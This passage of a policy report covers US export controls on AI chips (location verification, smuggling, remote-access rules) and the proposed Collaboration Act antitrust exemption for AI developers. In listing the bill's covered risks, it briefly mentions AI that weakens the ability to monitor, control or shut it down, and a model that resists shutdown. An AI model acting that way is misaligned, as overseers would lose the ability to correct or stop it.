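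A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby. A slow reply could mean that the chip was diverted or just that the network is congested. Using several landmarks around a data center gives a tighter estimate and fewer false alarms.

CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but may not be enough to distinguish Singapore from the data centers across the water in Johor. It also doesn't show who is using the chip.

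The method also depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret. Someone who extracted the key could leave a device in Malaysia to answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by tiny physical differences in its hardware instead. In small tests, this re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, though it would have to work across millions of chips. A smuggler could also disconnect a chip from the internet, but its failure to answer would give BIS a reason to send an inspector.

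CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compares signal timing with in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and other ways of locating a chip. Only signal timing and in-person inspections met all of its criteria (verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability). Feldgoise told Tavenner that the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them.

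These results weaken the case for the inventory option in the Chip Security Act. If the Commerce Department accepted inventory software alone, companies could comply using a method that CSET considers insecure. CSET still recommends letting companies choose their own methods at first, so that regulators can see which ones work. It also recommends that an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers, because a chip designer has a commercial interest in not finding smugglers among its customers.

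### Objections about cost, security and privacy

The cost of location verification looks small for a company of Nvidia's size. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a separate IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at $25,000 each per year, for an annual total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million. CSET is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Following up false alarms could well cost more than the servers.

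Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little unless regulators also know what system it is part of and who controls it. The point about context seems right, but the claim about feasibility looks weaker now that Nvidia is requiring some foreign customers to use its own location software.

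Nvidia's main worry is that foreign buyers will suspect American chips of containing hidden controls. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, states that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The June text is a little weaker. It says that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Department to require kill switches or hardware changes, but it leaves the department's other export powers intact. Foreign buyers who distrust Washington would probably notice that this is not a ban.

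Signal timing is not very intrusive because it gives a rough location and does not expose the data a chip is processing. The larger privacy concern is a separate power in the June text, which would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Foreign governments and companies might object to this record more than to the location checks.

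Other critics find the bill too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, points out that inspections need only be "periodic". If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can move things before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice. The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case supports this criticism. The Commerce Department could write rules that fix the problem by requiring surprise visits and serial number checks.

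The department could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from untracked foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding, but an administration that wanted to sell more chips would itself judge whether it had met them.

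### Paying for tips

People inside a smuggling operation often know things that a location check can't reveal, such as who the real customer is. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced by Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, is meant to encourage them to come forward. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement* reports that the bill would require BIS to set up a secure website for tips, reward people whose information could help lead to fines, and protect them from retaliation.

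The Securities and Exchange Commission has a similar program, which pays 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in large cases. At those rates, a tip that led to a fine the size of Applied Materials' would earn between $25 million and $76 million. A warehouse worker or salesperson might well report an employer for that much. But rewards depend on collecting fines, and the shell companies that do much of the smuggling may have no money to pay them. BIS would also need enough investigators to follow up the tips. The bill is not one of the three chip measures in the defense bill.

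### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use advanced American chips without smuggling any. For example, the New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to coverage of that report.

Older export rules mostly missed cloud access because they governed where a chip goes. If a data center in Malaysia legally buys a thousand H200s and rents them to a lab in Beijing, the chips stay in Malaysia. The lab sends its data and instructions over the internet and gets a trained model back. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

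Rental also makes smuggling harder to spot. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed serves Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. A rental company has an innocent reason to buy many chips and to have Chinese clients, which might otherwise be warning signs.

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the rental of computing power by restricting chip supplies according to who uses a data center. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers data centers that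 serve subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those countries.

Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure the chip bills use. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips or 333 B200 chips. Data centers count together if they are networked to work as one.

The rule should therefore restrict training more than everyday use. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips working closely together, which would put almost any suitable site over the limit. But a lab can answer users' questions from many smaller, unconnected sites. A Chinese company could probably still rent 700 H200s from each of a dozen unrelated providers.

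Data centers that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a provider that wants to keep buying American chips, but less so to one that already has all it needs. Sellers also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. According to Tang, data centers abroad that serve companies from countries such as China must identify their end users.

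Enforcement will depend on how well providers know their customers. A Chinese lab could rent through a shell company in Singapore, much as smugglers buy through one. But the rule has one advantage over shipment controls, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a smuggled chip is hard to recover.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Agencies rarely credit others with writing their rules, and the attribution fits Caputo and Curi's reporting that other officials had lost patience with Howard Lutnick's delays.

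The defense bill would turn this policy into law. Faisal reports that Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backs its language on remote access. If the provision works as Chris McGuire describes it, a later administration could not simply withdraw the November rule. As of 9 December, the negotiated text was due to go to the House Rules Committee that day and then to votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

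### Reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Reuters reported on 26 November 2026, in a story carried by The Business Times, that two leading Chinese developers, Z.AI and Moonshot, expected American measures to slow them down. Two people familiar with the matter said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One of them blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the new limits on computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of its overseas computing power.

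None of this shows that the November rule has delayed a model yet. It had been in force for only a week, and existing providers had until February to comply. Only Z.AI's delay had already happened, and the source attributed part of it to the safeguards. The other delays are forecasts, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access. The rule does not impose that, because rentals below the threshold need no license and BIS can license larger ones.

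Anonymous insiders are a reasonable source for a company's plans, and these accounts are specific enough to check against later releases, but they are much weaker evidence about causes. Developers often miss deadlines for large models because of technical problems, and an insider may prefer to blame the U.S. government. Readers also cannot tell whether the sources had a reason to make the rules look effective or harmful. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters. The same week, it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches models three or four times as large. If so, the company may be able to make up for some of the computing power it loses.

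The behavior of data center owners may be better evidence, because they have money at stake. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centers were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Rental prices would be expected to fall if Chinese customers were leaving, but they also fall when new chips come onto the market.

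## The proposed antitrust exemption and the case for it

American developers mostly fight covert distillation alone, each using only what it can see of its own customers. The Collaboration Act would let them share threat information, such as the accounts and network addresses behind an attack, with much less fear of antitrust suits. It would also let them agree to delay or limit their own AI, a much bigger change to the law than allowing them to share information.

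The antitrust exemption in the U.S. Senate's nine-page *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would apply to federal antitrust law and to state antitrust laws that do not conflict with it. It would therefore help protect AI developers against state attorneys general and private plaintiffs as well as federal agencies.

Any "non-Federal entity" could use the exemption. The bill takes this term from a 2015 cybersecurity law, where it covers companies, nonprofits and state and local governments but excludes foreign powers. A private company is not a foreign power merely because it is foreign, so a French developer could probably use the exemption.

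### The six covered risks

The exemption applies only to work on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The bill defines this as the potential for harm, so companies would not have to wait for any harm to happen. There are six:

- A covered nation (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran), or an entity it owns, controls or directs, could steal, distill, weaponize, train, develop or deploy AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
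- AI could substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, badly enough to affect security or public health or safety.
- AI could substantially weaken the ability of developers, users or the government to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
- AI could improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
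- AI could be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of those harms, or that benefits a covered nation.

Most of this list has nothing to do with foreign countries, although the sponsors present the bill mainly as a defense against China. For example, developers could use the exemption to work together on the problem of a model that resists being shut down, even if no foreign lab had tried to copy that model.

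The first item covers Chinese labs less clearly than the sponsors imply. A lab counts only if a covered nation owns, controls or directs it, and several leading Chinese labs are private companies. American developers could point out that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, but a court might want evidence about the particular lab. The last item is a safer basis because the bill's definition of unauthorized access includes "systematic querying" designed to distill a model, and it would not matter who made the copy if it could help people build cyber weapons.

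The bill's official title refers to "frontier model risks", but its definition of AI has no threshold for size or cost. Instead, the list of risks keeps the exemption from covering ordinary software.

### What companies could do together

Companies could give each other information or "assistance" to deal with a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a developer could lend a rival its engineers to investigate a break-in, or its chips to test a model for dangerous abilities.

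Companies could also agree to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. The bill does not cap how long a delay may last or how many companies may join. For example, the five largest developers could agree to stop training bigger models for a year if they met the bill's other conditions.

Both kinds of cooperation must have a security purpose as their "exclusive purpose", but the bill allows "an insubstantial part" of an action to have other purposes. A developer that shares a list of abusive accounts may also save money when it closes them, and a court would probably treat that as incidental. It would be less forgiving if the developer mainly wanted to learn who its rival's customers were.

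The bill includes no standard for measuring how much of an action serves another purpose, so emails and meeting notes would matter a great deal in a lawsuit. The test also depends on why companies cooperate, not on the results, so an agreement could qualify even if it cost customers a lot of money.

A company that receives information or help must use it for security and have "reasonable internal controls" against other uses. In practice, its security staff would need to keep a rival's data away from the people who set prices and plan products. A recipient without such controls would lose the exemption even if nobody misused the data. The company that sent the data would apparently keep its protection, because this condition applies only to recipients.

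### Proof, notice and injunctions

The exemption is an "affirmative defense". A plaintiff would still have to prove an antitrust violation, and the company would then have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk.

The exemption would help a company win a lawsuit, but it might not spare the company from fighting one. A plaintiff with a plausible claim could still demand internal documents and force the company to pay legal bills for years. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, calls the exemption a "safe harbor", which overstates its protection. Cautious company lawyers might still hesitate to rely on it.

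Companies could share information without notifying anyone first. Before starting an agreed delay or limit, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill does not require the department to approve the plan or the companies to wait for a reply, so they could start the delay the same day they send the notice.

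The department would have to keep the notice from the public, even if someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, and could use it only in connection with an injunction. Secrecy makes sense if the notice describes an unfixed security flaw. But unless the companies announced the agreement, which they would be free to do, customers and smaller competitors might never learn that a product was late because its maker had agreed with rivals to hold it back.

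The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to stop the cooperation. The exemption would not block the injunction if the companies failed to prove their defense or if the Attorney General showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall.

This second ground does not concern competition, so the Attorney General could not stop a sincere and effective security agreement for raising prices or keeping a useful product off the market. But AI that China develops can be a covered risk, so the Attorney General could argue that a long pause by American developers would let China overtake them. The companies would then have to end the agreement, though they would apparently remain protected from damages for their earlier conduct.

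### The clause on price-fixing and boycotts

The bill lists conduct that its provision on sharing information and assistance does not permit: price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization, boycotts, and exchanges of price or cost information. The provision on agreed delays and limits has no such list.

One likely reason is that such a list would undermine the provision on delays. Rivals who jointly withhold a product from customers are doing something close to a boycott, so a clause forbidding boycotts could cancel the protection for joint delays. That doesn't explain why the bill leaves out price-fixing, since developers can delay a model without agreeing on what to charge for it.

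An ordinary price-fixing deal would still be illegal, because it is not a way of "delaying or otherwise limiting" AI and the companies would almost certainly fail the purpose test. The omission matters more for boycotts and divided markets. Suppose three developers agree not to supply their best models to small resellers because they cannot check who the resellers' customers are. This agreement limits deployment, but it is also a boycott. The bill would protect it if the developers gave notice and proved they acted for security.

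The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (from Sen. Adam Schiff's office), gives a different impression. Its "What Stays Illegal" column includes price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts but omits that the bill preserves these bans only for sharing. The column on what companies can do covers sharing and assistance but not delays. Readers learn only that companies must notify the Justice Department before "any coordinated action", which is also inaccurate because most coordinated action under the bill needs no notice.

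The House sponsors were more open about agreed delays. *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Rep. George Whitesides's office, describes them as one of the two things the bill allows. It calls them limits on deploying "high-risk AI models", although the bill has no such category and also covers agreements to limit development and training. The Senate sponsors' one-page handout leaves out agreed delays, the part of the bill that departs furthest from existing law.

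### Two developers exchange a list of accounts

Suppose a developer notices 4,000 accounts that send similar questions around the clock and seem to share payment details, and it suspects that a Chinese lab is using them for covert distillation. It sends a rival the accounts' network addresses, usage patterns and "hashed" prompts, which are scrambled so the rival can look for matches without reading the originals. The rival finds 1,100 matching accounts among its own customers and sends back details of 300 more that the first developer had missed.

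The bill would probably protect this exchange. Systematic querying to distill a model counts as unauthorized access, and the bill covers the risk if the access benefits the Chinese government or if a copy could help with cyberattacks. The developers do not need to be certain who is behind the accounts. They could start sharing the same day, because the bill requires no notice.

Both companies receive data, so both need internal controls. If the rival's sales staff used the list to find large customers to poach, the rival would lose its protection. If the first developer included what each account paid, the companies would be exchanging price information, which the bill does not permit.

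A harder problem arises if the list includes an innocent customer, as some lists surely will. Suppose a software company in Singapore loses access to both developers' models and sues, alleging a boycott. The developers have a good defense if each decided for itself whether to close the account. But if they agreed to close every account on the list, the company could argue that this was a boycott and that the protection for sharing did not cover it.

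The developers could try to avoid this problem by using the other provision. Closing accounts limits the "use" of AI, so they could notify the Justice Department and present their promise as an agreed limit, which the boycott clause does not cover. They would still have to prove a security purpose, but a joint decision to cut off customers would then be easier to protect than the bill's list of forbidden conduct suggests.

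### Three developers hold back a model for 60 days

Suppose three developers each have a new model that is much better than existing ones at finding ways to break into software. They agree not to release these models to the public for 60 days. In the meantime, they give software makers access to find and fix flaws. Without an exemption, this agreement might be illegal per se.

Under the Collaboration Act, the developers would first notify the Antitrust Division. They would name the models, describe their hacking abilities and state how long the delay would last. If they later wanted to extend the delay to 90 days, they would probably need to send another notice, since the scope would have changed.

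A security company that planned to build a product on one of the models might find out about the agreement and sue. If it proved $20 million in lost profits, it could collect $60 million plus its lawyers' fees. The developers would have to prove their purpose. Test results and records of repaired flaws would help them, but an email from an executive pleased to have time to catch up would hurt their case.

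The developer furthest behind would have the hardest time proving good faith. If two of the models were ready on the first day and the third needed another 50 days of work, the third model's developer would give up 10 days of sales while its rivals gave up 60. Its concern about hacking might be sincere, but a judge would have reason to question it. The bill requires each company to prove its own good faith, so this developer could lose its defense while the others kept theirs. It is less clear whether an agreement would still qualify if only some of its members had joined it for security.

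The Attorney General might also try to stop the delay. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that the lead is now four to six months. A 60-day delay would use up between a third and a half of the current lead if foreign labs kept advancing at the same pace. The developers could reply that foreign labs cannot distill a model until they have access to it, so the delay would slow those labs too. A judge would have to decide how much Chinese progress depends on copying, which even specialists find hard to estimate.

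Much would also depend on who was in office. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have sought a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration has been dismissive.

### Why supporters want developers to act together

Schnabel and Crane make the most detailed case for the bill in their Just Security article. They developed a legislative proposal in 2025 through the Law Reform Institute, which Tim Schnabel heads. The institute advised the sponsors on the bill and has endorsed it.

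Supporters of the exemption argue that no single company can see a whole distillation campaign. The copying that Anthropic reported averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. The pattern is visible only across many accounts, so if a lab spreads its questions across four American developers, each sees only part of it.

Meserole testified that the Forum's members had to be "fairly conservative" about antitrust law even when discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed countering it at all. He runs the organization where those discussions would take place, so his testimony is useful evidence. But the Forum's members would benefit from an exemption, and he was describing their lawyers' caution, which may go further than the law requires.

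OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each found large campaigns without an exemption, which also weakens the supporters' case. Sharing information would probably have helped them find the campaigns sooner or find more accounts, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much they missed.

The argument is stronger for stopping a campaign. If several American developers have comparable models, a foreign lab needs access to only one of them. Suppose four developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of keeping the lab out. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If one developer improved its own chance to 95 percent, the combined chance would rise only to about 49 percent. If all four learned from each other and reached 95 percent, it would rise to about 81 percent.

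These numbers are only an illustration, and real defenses are not independent. But they show why a developer might gain from helping its rivals with security, and why its own spending has a limited effect on what foreign labs can learn.

Schnabel and Crane apply similar reasoning to delays. A developer that holds back a model on its own loses customers to rivals, and the public benefits little because anyone who wants to misuse or copy that kind of model can soon use a rival's. If all the leading developers wait, none of them loses customers to the others, and the public gets the extra time.

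The article gives the example of early access for the government. An executive order asks developers for a voluntary 30-day government review before they release new frontier models, and earlier reports suggested that officials had considered 90 days. A developer that offered 90 days while its rivals offered 30 would delay its own release by two months. Several developers might offer 90 days if they could all commit to it, but according to the article, fear of antitrust law would probably stop them from making that commitment.

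Schnabel and Crane also want protection for researchers who need to act quickly. A researcher who discovers an attack that also works on a competitor's model would naturally call someone there. Schnabel and Crane write that company lawyers do not find the law clear enough to let researchers do this freely. They quote a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that "risk-averse" legal teams would not allow much cooperation between ordinary employees of rival developers.

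Smaller companies have fewer options. The Frontier Model Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no startups, and SpaceXAI has not joined. The exemption would be open to members and nonmembers. This matters for distillation because a lab that the largest developers have shut out can try a smaller developer.

The main weakness in the argument is that antitrust law is not the only obstacle to cooperation between the leading companies. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also prevent it. The bill would permit cooperation without requiring it, so a developer that expected to win a race could still refuse to slow down. The bill would help most where companies already want to cooperate and only antitrust concerns stop them, which seems more likely for sharing lists of abusive accounts than for agreeing to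 long delays.

### Who supports the bill

The sponsors have assembled an unusually broad group of supporters. It includes two trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Association for Competitive Technology, along with conservative organizations such as the America First Policy Institute and AI safety advocates such as Encode AI. Health-ISAC, through which hospitals and other health organizations share information about security threats, argues that the benefits would reach well beyond AI companies.

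These groups want different things from the same text. In the statements that Sen. Jim Banks's office published, the Heritage Foundation's Autumn Dorsey wrote about Chinese espionage and distillation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also mentioned systems that escape "meaningful human control". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI said developers would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats, which may appeal to people who distrust the companies. None of the three directly mentioned agreed delays.

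Google is the only leading AI developer that the sponsors name as a supporter. In its statement, Google welcomed the chance to collaborate on threats and on "much-needed" standards and benchmarks. Standards can improve safety, but large companies can also use them to hinder smaller ones. The exemption would cover work on a standard only if the companies could show that it was almost entirely about a covered risk.

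American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, gave perhaps the most valuable endorsement. Its statement came from Gail Slater, its chair of competition and technology policy, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 2025. Slater acknowledged that information sharing between rivals can harm competition but considered the exemption "well crafted" to minimize the danger. Because she has run the office that would receive the notices, she has less reason than most to underestimate the risk of abuse. Her endorsement, too, was about sharing rather than delays.

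### From the June amendment to the December defense bill

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an early version of the antitrust exemption in June 2026 as an addition to the House defense bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains the same basic exemption but gives the government more power to override it.

Schiff and Banks filed a similar amendment to the Senate defense bill on 13 July. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that it was one of more than 100 amendments senators filed that day, and that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table". Senators could therefore take it up later, but they had not voted on its merits.

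The four sponsors introduced the standalone bill on 23 July, the day after the House passed its defense bill. They had changed several important provisions.

| Provision | House amendment, June | Senate amendment, 13 July | Collaboration Act, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice of a delay | Attorney General and Federal Trade Commission | Attorney General | Head of the Antitrust Division |
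| Who can seek the injunction | Attorney General or Federal Trade Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| What defeats the exemption | Either agency finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | Attorney General finds the same | For injunctions, companies fail to prove their defense, or Attorney General shows that overall risk would probably rise |
| What the delay provision protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Same | Coordinating or agreeing on a delay |
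| Distillation named in the risk from covered nations | No | No | Yes |

The change to the override favors the companies. Under both amendments, an official who found that companies were acting unreasonably could have taken away their exemption from the antitrust laws as well as their protection from an injunction. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate version left this finding to the Attorney General. Companies could therefore never have been sure that their protection would last. Under the July bill, the Attorney General has to persuade a judge, and harm to competition is no longer a reason to override a defense that the companies have proved. The Federal Trade Commission also loses its special role.

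The July bill also protects delays more clearly because it expressly covers agreements. The amendments referred to exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay, which left some doubt about whether they covered the agreement itself.

Other changes made the exemption narrower. The bill no longer counts harm to "national economic security" among the effects of an attack on infrastructure. It also requires a "substantial" risk of harm from self-improving AI, while the amendments required only a "reasonable" one.

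The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version, H.R. 9914. The cosponsors include Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, both of California, who together led a House task force on AI in 2024. Neither tracker recorded a hearing or a vote in the weeks after the bill's introduction.

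The defense bill offered a faster route. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported for Semafor on 17 September that earlier that year senators "had secured" a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defense legislation. That wording and the headline's "sought" imply that the exemption was no longer in the bill by then.

The antitrust exemption does not appear to have returned. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on the 8 December text, lists the three chip measures but no antitrust exemption. This is weak evidence, because the story is about export controls and the defense bill covers many unrelated subjects. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives has separate divisions for forests and water projects, and another called "Other Matters", where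 a short antitrust provision could easily be overlooked. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) also reported that the House and Senate had released versions that still differed, so negotiators might still have changed the text before a vote.

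## Whether current law already allows the sharing

Competitors can already exchange a good deal of information legally, and several antitrust specialists think existing law can handle cooperation on AI safety. On that view, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reassure developers with a short statement, and Congress would not need to act. Supporters of the Collaboration Act reply that in-house lawyers decide what engineers may tell a rival and refuse permission when the law is unclear.

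The dispute is partly about what the law allows and partly about what stops companies from sharing, so both sides could be right. A lawyer may block an exchange that a court would have allowed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter cooperation even if the fear is not well founded.

### What courts ask about exchanges of information

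A court first looks for an agreement behind the exchange. If competitors swap price lists and then all charge the same price, the swap can be evidence of a price-fixing agreement, which is illegal per se. Without such an agreement, the court applies the rule of reason and asks whether the exchange itself is likely to weaken competition.

Whether current law allows the sharing depends mostly on the kind of information and on how few companies dominate the market. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who told each other, on request, what they had last charged particular customers. The companies supplied about 90 percent of the boxes in the southeastern United States, and the exchange kept prices from falling as far as they otherwise might have. But in 1978 the Court said that exchanging price information does not always harm competition. In a 2001 case about oil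 companies that compared salaries, a federal appeals court also asked whether the information was current, specific and available to the public.

Threat information about AI is usually current, specific and secret, and only a few companies make the leading models. But the information has little to do with prices. A suspicious network address, or a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, does not help a developer predict what a rival will charge.

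The closest precedent for sharing lists of suspicious accounts may be a 1925 Supreme Court case about cement. Contractors could reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price. Some reserved the full amount from several manufacturers at once. If the market price rose, they took all of it and used the extra elsewhere. The manufacturers compared their contracts to catch them, and the Court held that sharing information to prevent this kind of fraud was lawful. A lab that opens thousands of accounts under false names with several developers deceives sellers in much the same way.

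Lower courts have also allowed competitors to warn each other about customers who don't pay their bills, as long as each competitor decides for itself whether to keep selling to them. By analogy, two AI developers could probably compare suspicious accounts, but they would take a bigger legal risk if they agreed to close them all.

None of these cases involved AI, and a lawyer also has to consider the cost of being wrong. If an exchange is 98 percent likely to be lawful but losing in court would cost $150 million after trebling, the expected cost is $3 million plus legal fees, while much of the benefit goes to a competitor. Private suits are a real risk. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reported that AI users had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. The suit has probably made the companies' lawyers more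 cautious about any contact with rivals, even though the reported claim is not about threat information.

### What the 2024 withdrawal changed

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines explaining how they judged collaboration between competitors. The agencies considered it riskier for competitors to share information about prices, output, costs and strategic plans than other kinds of information, and riskier to share current information than old.

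The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, after the FTC's three Democratic commissioners outvoted its two Republicans, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Bloomberg Law's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reported the agencies' objections that the guidelines did not account for AI and algorithmic pricing and risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes". In their joint statement, the agencies also noted that the guidelines relied on older policy documents no longer in effect.

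Withdrawing the guidelines did not change the law. Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the agencies cautioned companies not to read the withdrawal as a change in how the agencies examine collaborations. The guidelines' general safe harbor applied only to groups with up to 20 percent of a market, and the leading AI developers together have far more. Losing it therefore mattered less to them than losing a government document that an in-house lawyer could cite when approving a plan.

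The Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on replacement guidance in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security lists RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute among the groups that asked the agencies to cover AI security in the guidance. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, proposed that the agencies normally apply the rule of reason to joint safety testing and add safe harbors where appropriate.

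Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top US official said in September enforcers needed to hear more about AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. A cautious lawyer would be unlikely to treat that statement as permission.

### Asking the government first

Companies have three formal ways to reduce the risk before they start working together.

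| Route | What companies get | How long it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | A statement of whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan | Often months | Does not bind states or private plaintiffs |
| FTC advisory opinion | Advice on the plan from the commission or its staff | Often months | Does not bind states or private plaintiffs, and the commission can withdraw it |
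| Notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Ordinary instead of treble damages if they lose a lawsuit | Companies file within 90 days of signing an agreement and need no approval | Covers only certain joint research, production and standards work |

The Just Security article calls the letters and opinions too slow for urgent collaboration. The agencies can issue them much faster when they make them a priority. In March 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests related to COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The department cleared a plan by several medical suppliers in early April.

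The department also approved plans for sharing threat information through a cybersecurity program for the electric power industry in 2000 and a platform run by the company CyberPoint in 2014. Both letters covered continuing programs, so participants did not need a new letter for each threat. A letter to AI developers could similarly describe in advance what engineers may tell each other during an attack. That would address much of the complaint about speed, but a private plaintiff could still sue.

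The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the companies have also filed a notice, private plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, plus legal costs, instead of triple that amount. A plaintiff who proves $10 million in losses would therefore collect $10 million instead of $30 million, plus legal costs. Both rules also apply to similar claims under state law.

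In Just Security, Schnabel and Crane doubt that this route helps AI developers, because researchers who need to talk quickly won't have a formal contract. That is true of a phone call between two engineers, but the objection is less convincing for the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have signed a written agreement to share information. The Act covers ventures that exchange and analyze research information, so some of the Forum's work might qualify, though merely exchanging customer accounts probably would not.

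Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and the most common response was to ask for guidance instead. One wanted "prompt (!)" replies to requests for letters and opinions. Another thought a business review letter would suit the problem but wished they had more confidence in today's agencies.

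The Chamber had asked these experts about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities, which are legally riskier than sharing threat information. An expert who thinks existing law can deal with a slowdown would presumably think it can also deal with sharing a list of network addresses. But the Chamber chose the panel and published the answers without names, so the answers are not a representative survey of antitrust lawyers.

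### The cybersecurity precedent

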